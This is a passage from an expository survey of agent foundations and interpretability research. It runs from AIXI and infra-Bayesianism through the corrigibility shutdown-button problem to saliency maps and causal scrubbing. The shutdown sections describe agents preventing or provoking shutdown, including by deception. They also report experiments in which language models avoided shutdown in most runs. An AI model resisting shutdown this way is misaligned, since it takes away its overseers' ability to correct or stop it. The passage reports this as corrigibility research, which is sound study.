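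Suppose one of the programs, with *L* bits, describes the world correctly. AIXI's probability for any sequence of observations is a weighted sum of the probabilities from all programs. The correct program has weight 2^−*L*, so AIXI's probability is at least 2^−*L* times the correct program's. If prediction error is measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, AIXI's total error exceeds the correct program's by at most *L* bits, however long it runs. This bound on prediction error doesn't show that AIXI acts well.

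Realizability is the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. It fails for AIXI in any world that contains AIXI, because AIXI considers only computable hypotheses and no program can compute AIXI's choices. Computing them would require knowing what every program will eventually do, including programs that run forever. Realizability also fails for an agent that could run on a real computer, because such an agent, like Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, is smaller than its world. Alex Altair, an independent researcher in agent foundations, writes in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that AIXI is "not sufficient" for his purposes but useful for comparison.

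When realizability fails, a Bayesian learner can become very confident in a false hypothesis. For example, suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 70% of the time or that it lands heads 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. Getting ten more heads than tails in 100 tosses of a fair coin is not unusual. A learner that started with even odds would then hold odds of nearly 4,800 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, and a later run of tails could make it just as sure of the second.

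### Planning for the worst member of a set

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis leave part of the world undescribed. MIRI (2020) listed it among its most interesting public work of that year, as a way to model reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. In place of one probability distribution, a hypothesis is a set of them, containing every distribution that fits what the agent claims to know. The agent works out the expected reward of each action under the least favourable distribution in the set, and picks the action for which this worst case is best:

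choose *a* to maximise the minimum, over all *ν* in the set, of the expected reward of *a* under *ν*.

The truth only has to lie somewhere in the set, which is much easier to arrange than an exact match.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process, perhaps a malicious one, picks new probabilities within these ranges before every play. The worst-case probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always plays the second machine and wins at least 40% of plays on average. It does this even if the first machine has been paying out more often, because the process may be trying to lure it into switching.

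A Bayesian agent has to choose exact probabilities before it can act, and an unlucky choice leads it to play the first machine. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison in this experiment depends on giving the Bayesian agents extreme starting beliefs. A Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the allowed range would also play the second machine.

Even so, the two approaches can give different results. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses a classic puzzle about an urn with an unknown mix of 100 red and black balls. Suppose an agent thinks the probability of red could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Planning for the worst, it values a $100 bet on red at $40, and a $100 bet on black also at $40. If it used any single probability, the two values would add up to $100. In experiments, people are similarly more cautious about the unknown urn than about one known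 to hold 50 balls of each colour.

Learning requires a special update rule because the least favourable distribution may change after an observation. An agent that only recalculated the worst case could abandon a plan it had good reason to make. The infra-Bayesian rule therefore records the reward each distribution assigned to the possibilities that the observation ruled out, and adds it as a constant when comparing worst cases later.

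Kosoy's thesis proves the kind of finite-time bound that logical induction lacks. The bound concerns regret, which here is the amount by which the algorithm's total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the correct sets from the start. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights afresh each day. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. The algorithm learns the steady total and plans for the worst split. After *N* days, its total regret is at most about √*N*, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The bound on average daily regret therefore falls roughly tenfold when *N* grows a hundredfold.

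Kosoy describes this weaker benchmark as a trade-off for making weaker assumptions. An algorithm could meet the bound and still do far worse than a planner who noticed that everyone goes to the beach when it's hot. The bound still assumes some realizability. If the total number of trips drifts over the years, the true behaviour falls outside the set and the bound no longer applies. The thesis also covers only problems that start afresh each round. Kosoy hoped that later work would extend it to problems in which the consequences of an action persist, as they do for almost any AI system that acts in the world.

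The agent that Aryal and colleagues built is, by their account, the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. In their most informative experiment, one of two machines pays better, but in "risky" worlds the better one occasionally costs the player 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worse case. They compared it with Bayesian agents that always take the action that looks best:

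| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Worst-case planning protected the agent against a badly wrong estimate of the risk, but did no better than planning with a correct estimate. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times higher. A developer would have to decide which possibilities to include in the set, since an agent that prepares for every conceivable disaster may do nothing useful.

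Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that this is far from practice. Their agent handles a finite number of outcomes, a small number of hypotheses, and problems with no lasting state. Its regret bounds are linear, so they do not guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks. They leave open how to scale the method to three features of modern AI systems: continuous states, large sets of hypotheses, and function approximation (using a model such as a neural network to estimate values too numerous to store).

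### Where the agent ends and the world begins

AIXI and the slot-machine players are also assumed to be outside the world, like Alexei at his video game, and to interact with it only through a fixed channel. Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, breaks this assumption because a predictor responds to the agent's way of deciding before the agent acts. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, an open box contains $1, and a closed box contains $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability *α*, taking only the closed box earns 10*α* on average and taking both earns 10(1 − *α*) + 1, so taking only the closed box is better when *α* exceeds 0.55. The infra-Bayesian agent chose correctly, but only after its designers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing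 to learn.

Scott Garrabrant, one of the creators of logical induction, approached the boundary itself with Cartesian frames in 2020. MIRI contrasts them with the usual model, in which the agent, the environment and the channel between them are fixed from the start. Cartesian frames derive these features from a way of dividing up the situation. A frame is a table with a row for each way the agent could be, a column for each way the rest of the world could be, and the resulting outcome in each cell. The following frame describes someone deciding about an umbrella:

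| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry |
| Never take it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, dry |
| Take it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, dry |
| Take it only if it stays dry | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry |

The table determines what the agent can observe, even though it doesn't include eyes, sensors or any other input. An agent can observe an event if, for any two rows, some row matches the first wherever the event happens and the second wherever it doesn't. The agent in this table can observe rain, but it couldn't without the last two rows. An agent controls an event if the event always happens in one row and never happens in another, as with carrying an umbrella in the first two rows.

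So no agent can both observe and control the same event. If it could, some row would rule the event out wherever it happens and guarantee it wherever it doesn't, which is a contradiction. Garrabrant used similar definitions to specify when one agent is part of another and to recover the order of events in time. The same outcomes can fill different tables, with a person as the agent in one and a household in another.

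Garrabrant's definitions showed that observation and control make sense without a fixed input channel, but not how to find the table for a physical system. To apply them to a trained network, a researcher would first have to decide which of its possible states count as rows, and the weights don't determine that. Cartesian frames are therefore a more accurate language for stating a guarantee about an agent inside its world, but they don't bound what such an agent will do.

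### Whether theory can come first

Altair's essay *Agent foundations* defends this approach by comparing it to computability theory, the study of which problems a machine can solve. Alan Turing's 1936 paper preceded general-purpose electronic computers, and Altair seriously doubts that experiments resolved any of its difficulties. He adds that researchers have worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before the machines exist. His own research agenda uses proofs to understand how systems behave and doesn't aim at "provably-safe AGI" (an AI with general abilities and a proof of its safety).

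A commenter on the essay replied that computation may be a rare case of an idea with a neat definition, and that people remember the mathematics that proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. The commenter also pointed out that a proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time has little practical use if the constants are enormous. Another reader countered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thought experiments contributed to relativity and other central theories. The first commenter answered that those theories lasted because scientists later tested them.

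The comparison with Turing supports impossibility results in agent foundations better than it supports positive ones. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. His imaginary machines had unlimited memory, so a real computer cannot do anything they cannot. Impossibility results such as the Löbian obstacle carry over to weaker reasoners of the same kind in much the same way. A theorem that an ideal reasoner has some good property does not carry over, because a weaker reasoner may lack that property. Using such a theorem also requires a proof of how far a given real system can fall short of the ideal. Kosoy's regret bounds come closest to this, since they cover an explicit algorithm after a finite number of rounds, though only for problems much simpler than those that developers train networks to solve.

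## From ideal agents to trained networks

The proof-based agents, AIXI and the infra-Bayesian agents all pursue a goal or reward that a designer has specified. MIRI's researchers also studied what a designer should specify, and they got stuck on the seemingly easy case of an agent that lets people switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals give it a reason to resist. The researchers used a shutdown button as a simple model of correction in general and did not plan to fit one to a real machine.

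### The shutdown button

In the model, the agent acts once, people then either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. A utility function assigns each outcome a number of points, and the agent picks whatever gives the most points on average. Suppose finishing its task is worth 10 points and shutting down after a press is worth 5. If the agent leaves the button alone, people press it half the time. The agent can also cut the chance of a press to 10%, for instance by deceiving people, or raise it to 90%, but the effort of doing either lowers the value of the finished task to 9. The table gives the agent's average score for each choice when shutting down is worth 5, 10 or 12 points.

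| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 |

At 5 points, the agent tries to prevent its button from being pressed, and at 12 it tries to get it pressed. The second mistake may be more dangerous, because an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately cause harm to make people press it.

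At 10 points the agent leaves the button alone. With these numbers any value between 7.75 and 10.25 would work, but the range narrows towards 10 as interference gets easier. The right value also changes with the agent's prospects. If the agent wins the lottery and can achieve far more, 10 points for shutting down is too little, and it again has a reason to protect itself.

Soares and colleagues also considered penalizing deception and interference. They were unhappy with this idea because they wanted an agent with no reason to look for ways to avoid a press of the shutdown button. A penalized agent would still gain from avoiding a press, so it would have a reason to search for methods that the penalty's definition missed.

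### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed adjusting the value of shutdown so that a press never makes the agent better or worse off. According to *Utility indifference*, a page on LessWrong, this was the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues analysed a version of it. Let *U*ₙ be the points for the normal task, *U*ₛ the points for shutting down properly, and *a* the agent's first action. Without a press the agent receives *U*ₙ. After a press it receives *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*), where

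*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*]

and E[…] means the expected value. The correction pays the agent what it would have expected to earn without a press, and subtracts what it expects to earn from shutting down. In the first row of the table, an agent that leaves the button alone gets a correction of 10 − 5 = 5, so it expects 10 points with or without a press. If it interferes in either direction, it expects 9 points with or without a press. It therefore leaves the button alone.

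Soares and colleagues required that the agent shut down after a press, have no reason to prevent a press, have no reason to cause one, build other machines only if they also shut down after a press, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. The correction meets the first requirement and, on a suitable reading, the last, but it does not meet the fourth at all. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Including a shutdown function reduces its score for work by 0.1 points, and *U*ₛ is −1,000 if the machines keep running after a press. With the function, the agent expects 9.9 points whether or not the button is pressed. Without it, the agent expects 10 points if there is no press, and also 10 if there is one, because the correction adds 1,010 to −1,000, so it leaves the function out.

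The correction removes the agent's reason to give up points to change the chance of a press, but it creates new reasons to prevent or cause one. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and that nobody intends to press the button. If the agent does nothing, it expects 5 points. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button goes unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10 points, and the correction makes a press worth 10 as well. With the arm, the agent expects 10 points instead of 5, so it builds it. By the same reasoning, it would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads.

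Both failures occur because the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypotheticals might fix the coin example. They found the machinery example harder to fix, because compensating the agent for shutdown is central to the method. Armstrong's own version avoids that failure, but makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

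Even *U*ₛ, the utility function for shutting down, is difficult to write. If an agent stops controlling its cranes as soon as someone presses the shutdown button, it could injure people nearby. If it first takes down its half-finished building, it has to keep running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide-open".

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

In *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about a broader class of agents, which need not maximise expected utility. He assumed six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and has no aversion to interfering with the shutdown button in itself. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause one.

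The second theorem implies that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefers more facts among runs of the same length. The theorem assumes, among other things, completeness, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run, at most 6 are ties, so in at least 30 the agent has a preference about when it stops.

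The third theorem shows that patience makes this worse. An agent that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it discovering those 101. Less patient agents would sacrifice less to avoid shutdown, but they would also be less useful.

Thornley intended the theorems as a guide, since an agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. His later proposal drops completeness. The agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are. With some further conditions, this implies that the agent never sacrifices anything to make one length more likely than another. Thornley and colleagues first tested a training method for this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, using simple agents that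 move around a grid. The method reduces the reward each time the agent repeats a length, so that the agent learns to choose lengths at random.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the tests to language models. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly driven some of their results, and repeated the experiments with larger models and a random order. One training question in the October 2026 revision lets the model choose between shutdown after 50,000 steps, with an analysis that scores 5 or 3, and shutdown after 100,000 steps, with one that scores 9 or 7. A model with the intended preferences chooses at random between the 5 and the 9. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the same shutdown time and 1 means choosing each equally often, four models trained this way scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on new questions, compared with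 less than 0.06 after conventional training. The four models almost never chose the lower-scoring analysis for a given shutdown time.

In a harder test, the models could give up some of their score to change the odds of an early shutdown. One question gives a 65% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 3 and a 35% chance of a late one with a score of 9, an average of 5.1. The model can change the odds to 25% and 75% by writing a script to manage its own running time, but this lowers both scores by 2. The average rises to 5.5 even though the model scores lower at each length, so an agent that maximises its expected score writes the script and a neutral agent doesn't. Compared with conventional training, the new training lowered the share of answers that gave up score to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points. This is encouraging evidence about the models' tendencies, but Thornley's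 argument holds only if the agent satisfies the conditions in every situation where it could resist shutdown.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance. In the training question above, a model that picks each length half the time averages 7 points, while always picking the higher-scoring length would earn it 9. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness relative to the best score at the chosen length, so their near-perfect results don't include this loss. The loss arises only when the agent can choose how long it runs.

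Thorstad also doubts that shutdown is as hard as the theorems suggest. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. He explains this by distinguishing conditional from unconditional preferences. The example is better evidence that an agent will obey a request than that it will let someone make one, since a dog can learn to eat things out of its owner's sight.

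Other researchers propose changing the agent's goal or its relationship to the user. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends systems that aim to be shut down, and argues that they need not manipulate people into shutting them down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of a game in which the machine tries to satisfy human preferences and a person sends it a message that includes a shutdown instruction.

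### A network has no line for its goal

Soares and colleagues could ask what happens when shutdown is worth 5 or 12 because their agent contains a utility function and uses it to make each choice. The developers of a neural network have no such number to set. They choose only the loss or reward that guides training. A developer could add a correction like *f* to the reward, but that would only influence which weights training produces, without putting *f* itself anywhere in the finished network.

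Thornley applies this to the obvious remedy, which is to train an agent not to interfere with its button. Developers could put the agent in a situation where it can block a person's path to the button, and lower its reward whenever it does. After enough rounds, it stops blocking. It may have learned a general aversion to interference, or only an aversion to standing in the way. A capable agent could also mislead people, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Developers could train against each of these, but they still wouldn't know whether the aversion covered methods they hadn't thought of or would hold against a larger temptation than any in training.

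Experiments with language models also suggest that resistance to shutdown can depend on details no designer set. In a study that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers instructed them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they instructed it to put shutdown above everything else.

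Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. Thorstad notes that nothing harmful was at stake in the original task, and that most of the thirteen models gave little sign of resistance. He reasonably concludes that the results are weak evidence about catastrophes. They also offer little reassurance to anyone who wants a guarantee, because with small changes in wording, models went from resisting nearly always to never resisting.

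### What coherence arguments prove

Coherence arguments gave theorists a reason to expect utility functions even in systems that nobody had built around one. These arguments begin with how inconsistent preferences can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a dollar for each swap to something it prefers. If it starts with tea, it pays for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again, spending $3 to end up with the drink it started with.

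John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences between gambles are complete and free of loops like the one above, and they meet two further conditions on how gambles combine, then an observer can assign each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average. This assignment is called a utility function. It represents the agent's preferences, but the theorem does not establish how the agent produces them.

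It also leaves open whether a given network meets the conditions. Training might remove the most harmful inconsistencies, but an agent can fail a condition without ending up worse off. For example, an agent might have no preference between a holiday in Oslo and one in Rome, with or without breakfast, but prefer Rome with breakfast to Rome without. It might then swap Rome with breakfast for Oslo, and Oslo for Rome without breakfast, which would leave it worse off. It can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing the second swap. Thornley's proposal relies on gaps in preferences like this one, so if coherence arguments showed that every capable agent must have complete preferences, his agents could not keep those gaps.

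A utility function can also be too easy to find. If an outcome includes everything an agent does, anyone can describe even an erratic network as a perfect maximiser by assigning 1 point to whatever the network does in each situation and 0 to anything else. Writing this function down requires a complete record of the network's behaviour, so no one can use it to predict anything the record doesn't already contain.

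The arguments in *Corrigibility* about an agent's reasons to resist correction would apply to a trained network only if a fairly simple utility function matched its choices, including choices in situations nobody has tested. Even then, the function might not exist as a separate part of the network that a developer could read or edit. A simple account of one goal could also mislead because, as Thorstad points out, an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want. Avoiding shutdown could serve one of them and still be the wrong choice overall.

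### Foundations without gradient descent

One way to avoid these problems is to build AI by a different method that makes its reasoning understandable from the start. MIRI began trying this in 2017. It described the work as a search for new low-level foundations for optimisation and for parts of thinking that could be "very transparent as cognition", along with experiments on particular alignment problems. It kept most of the details private. In December 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointment with the concrete results.

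A year later Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The project had aimed to develop practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Progress was also slow enough that he thought advanced AI might arrive before the work could matter.

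If the project failed because of poor execution, another team could still pursue the idea, but a flaw in the theory could be evidence against similar projects elsewhere. So little has been published that outsiders can't tell which it was. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory, and some staff tried to rescue the project while others left. MIRI's leaders remained just as pessimistic about most of the alternatives.

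A MIRI staff member explained in an online discussion that MIRI was scaling back the 2017 directions but still pursuing agent foundations and embedded agency, correcting some readers who had taken the announcement as a verdict on all of agent foundations. An attempt to replace the way developers build AI had failed, and without a replacement, any theory of agents had to connect somehow to trained networks.

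### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has worked on one connection between theories of ideal agents and trained networks. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds, if they learn about the same world, will mostly arrive at the same high-level concepts. For example, predicting how a tank of gas will affect the room around it requires the gas's temperature and pressure, but not the position of each molecule. On this view, the world determines which summaries are useful. If the hypothesis is true and covers the concepts that matter for safety, a trained network should contain something close to those concepts, which a developer could use to state a goal or check for one.

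Wentworth's early theorems described which information survives as it passes through a very long chain of intermediate variables. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique. They objected that the theorems concerned infinite limits while the arguments built on them were about finite systems, that several of the main claims had no proof, and that there had been few experiments.

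A later result answers part of the first objection. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain it with different hidden variables (latents). It examines when one agent's latent must be a function of the other's, so that anyone who knew the second agent's latent could in principle work out the first's.

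A coin gives a simple case. Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, and both agents watch 1,000 tosses of a single coin. The first agent's latent is the kind of coin. It has two properties that make it a natural latent:

- Once the agent knows the kind of coin, the first 500 tosses provide no further information about the last 500.
- Either set of 500 tosses is enough to identify the kind of coin, since one kind averages 100 heads and the other 400.

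The second agent might use a different latent that also makes the two halves of the tosses independent once its value is known. When that value is fixed, the kind of coin can still be determined from either half, and the two results always agree. Two independent results can always agree only if neither can vary. So the kind of coin can't vary once the second agent's latent is fixed, which means it is a function of that latent.

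In the example, each half identifies the coin with a tiny chance of error. Real concepts would meet the conditions only approximately, so it matters that Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem still holds with small errors of this sort. They also show that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions would guarantee a translation.

To apply the theorem to a network, a researcher would have to establish several things the theorem assumes. The two agents must make the same predictions, but a network that exceeds human abilities will presumably predict some things better than its users do. The network's own latents must separate the observations in the way the theorem requires. The researcher would also have to show that a concept such as deception is a natural latent, which is much less obvious than it is for the kind of coin or the temperature of a gas.

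Even if all of this holds, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. That translation could be as complicated as a cipher, leaving the concept in the network in a form nobody could recognise. To find it, researchers have to examine the network's weights and activations, and the theorem does not show where to look.

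## Early explanations of networks and the tests they failed

Interpretability researchers were already examining weights and activations without a theory of agents to guide them. They found it fairly easy to produce explanations of what a network was doing, but much harder to tell correct explanations from ones that only looked convincing. When they devised stricter tests, several popular kinds of explanation failed.

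### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map that highlights the pixels behind a network's answer, such as "fish". The simplest kind uses the same calculus as training, but applies it to the pixels instead of the weights. It scores each pixel by how much a small change in that pixel would raise or lower the network's score for "fish". Together, these pixel scores form the gradient. For a tiny model that computes 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, the gradient is 3 for the first input and −2 for the second. Gradient maps of photographs often look like scattered specks, so researchers invented variants that gave cleaner pictures, and often judged them by how sensible the pictures looked.

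In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't rely on people judging whether a map looks right. They took a network that recognised objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing it had learned was left. A saliency map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal as the weights are replaced.

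| Method | How it scores the image | Map after randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a small change in each pixel | Changes |
| GradCAM | Importance of each region, from the last layer that keeps track of position | Changes |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient as the image brightens from black to normal, times the pixel's brightness | Looks similar, but the positive and negative scores no longer match |
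| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values dropped at each layer | Stays the same |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Stays the same |

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. Their network memorised these labels, getting more than 95% of the training images right but doing no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence for the network's answer, although the network had learned nothing about what a 0 looks like.

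Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that outlines objects without using a network. Integrated gradients had a different problem because it multiplies by brightness. Black pixels therefore always score zero, and a white digit on a black background shows up as a digit whatever the weights are. Such a map could easily mislead a developer looking for the fishermen's fingers, because if it looks the same for a trained network and a random one, it can't reveal that the trained network relies on fingers.

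*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) then found that the test's results depended on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed on pictures that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the right answer. When a picture contains a single object, an outline of it can look much like a correct map, so the original test may have been unfair to some methods. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) includes it in a review of evaluation methods, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to its own new method.

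### What an attribution can't reveal

A method can depend on the weights and still fail to answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved this for methods that are complete and linear, two properties that had seemed to be advantages. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the example being explained and its average output on some baseline, such as a black image. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that divides the output among the inputs with a formula from game theory.

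The problem appears even in a model with one input. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants by income alone, with a baseline income of zero. For an applicant who earns $50,000, completeness then requires the attribution to income to equal the model's output at $50,000 minus its output at zero.

| Model | Output at $0 | At $40,000 | At $50,000 | At $60,000 | Attribution at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
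| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |

The applicant wants to know whether earning more would help. It would help under model A and hurt under model B, but income's attribution score is 0.4 for both. Models A and C treat this applicant and anyone with a similar income identically, but the score is 0.4 for A and 0 for C. The score depends on what the model does at an income of zero, which is irrelevant to the applicant's question.

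Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any two ways a model might behave near an example, there is a model that behaves in the first way and another that behaves in the second, and both receive the same attribution. If a user applies any rule to tell the two behaviours apart from the attribution alone, the rule's worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours can't add up to more than 100%, which a coin flip already achieves.

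The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously within a neighbourhood of the example, the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood, and the family of models can combine any behaviour near the example with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet these conditions, but linear models don't, and the methods work for them.

A worst-case theorem does not establish whether training produces the models it describes, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on standard datasets and checked whether the attributions could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. The plain gradient sometimes did better on simple tabular data, and it provably works for small enough changes, but on images every method they tried was about as good as guessing. They sensibly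 recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times with the input changed, which means the user is again relying on testing.

More recent work has found another limit, which applies when inputs nearly duplicate each other. If a person's height appears in both inches and centimetres, one trained model may rely on the inches and an equally accurate one on the centimetres. A ranking of inputs by importance cannot stay the same for both models unless it is wrong about one of them or leaves the two heights unordered. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this, and a computer has checked its short central argument.

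### Replacing one part at a time

Circuits make a different kind of claim, about which of a network's parts do the work. Researchers test such claims by interfering with the parts while the network runs. One common technique, activation patching, can be applied to a language model that has to finish the sentence "Anna and Ben were cooking, and Ben handed the salt to":

1. Run the model on a slightly different sentence, "Anna and Ben were cooking, and Anna handed the salt to", and record all its activations. The natural next word here is "Ben".
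2. Run it on the original sentence, where the natural next word is "Anna", and note how much higher it scores "Anna" than "Ben".
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite the activations of one part with those recorded in step 1. The later layers continue from there.
4. See how far the gap between "Anna" and "Ben" has shrunk or reversed.

If overwriting a part switches the answer to "Ben", that part carries information about who is handing over the salt. Testing each part this way gives a first sketch of a circuit.

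Ablation uses the same idea to remove a part's contribution. The researcher overwrites the part's activations with zeros, with their average over many inputs, or with their values on a randomly chosen input. For example, in the small network that did modular addition with Fourier transforms, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum zeroed the frequencies they believed the network used, and its errors rose sharply. Zeroing other frequencies had no effect.

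The result of such a test depends on what replaces the part's output. Suppose a part outputs 5 on every input. It carries no information about the input, but later layers may rely on that 5, so setting it to zero could break the network and make the part look important. Replacing it with its value on a random input leaves it at 5, so nothing changes. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, recommends random inputs for this reason. When researchers say that a part doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, and swapping in its value from another input tests that.

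### Causal scrubbing

Until then, researchers had mostly designed a new check for each circuit. Redwood's team wanted one procedure that could score almost any explanation. To use it, a researcher draws the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. The diagram determines which activations should be interchangeable.

Suppose the inputs are lists of three numbers, and the explanation is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D combines the two results. Part C and the third number play no role. If this explanation is right, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) can be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both lists. C's activation can come from any list. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at once, choosing the replacements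 at random, repeats this many times, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

Redwood's team tried this on a small network that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. It isn't enough to count brackets: "())(" has two of each kind, but its second closing bracket has nothing to close. Their explanation was that some of the network's attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in a text, compare the number of opening and closing brackets and check that the string starts with an opening one. Another head checks that no bracket is left without a partner. On a scale where 100% is the intact network and 0% is what it would score if someone shuffled the correct answers, they obtained these results:

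| Explanation tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| What the heads check, and how the network does the counting | 88% |
| What the heads check, and how it finds unpartnered brackets | 84% |
| All of these together | 72% |

The explanation clearly captures something about the network, but it is hard to say how much. The 72% score can't be read as the share of the network that is understood, because the scores are based on loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. With all the swaps in place, the loss was 1.22. This is worse than the 0.57 that a program would get by ignoring the brackets and always giving a 26% chance of balance, which was the proportion of test strings that were balanced. The explanation does better on accuracy, since the network still got 82% of strings right after the swaps, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

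The other, better-known test case was the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. Suppose a story mentions Ms Quillfeather, and the model reads her name as two pieces, "Quill" and "feather". When "Quill" appears again, the head attends to the piece that followed it last time and predicts "feather". In the standard account, an earlier head labels each piece of text with the piece before it, so "feather" carries the label "Quill". The induction head then finds the piece whose label matches the current piece, and copies that labelled piece.

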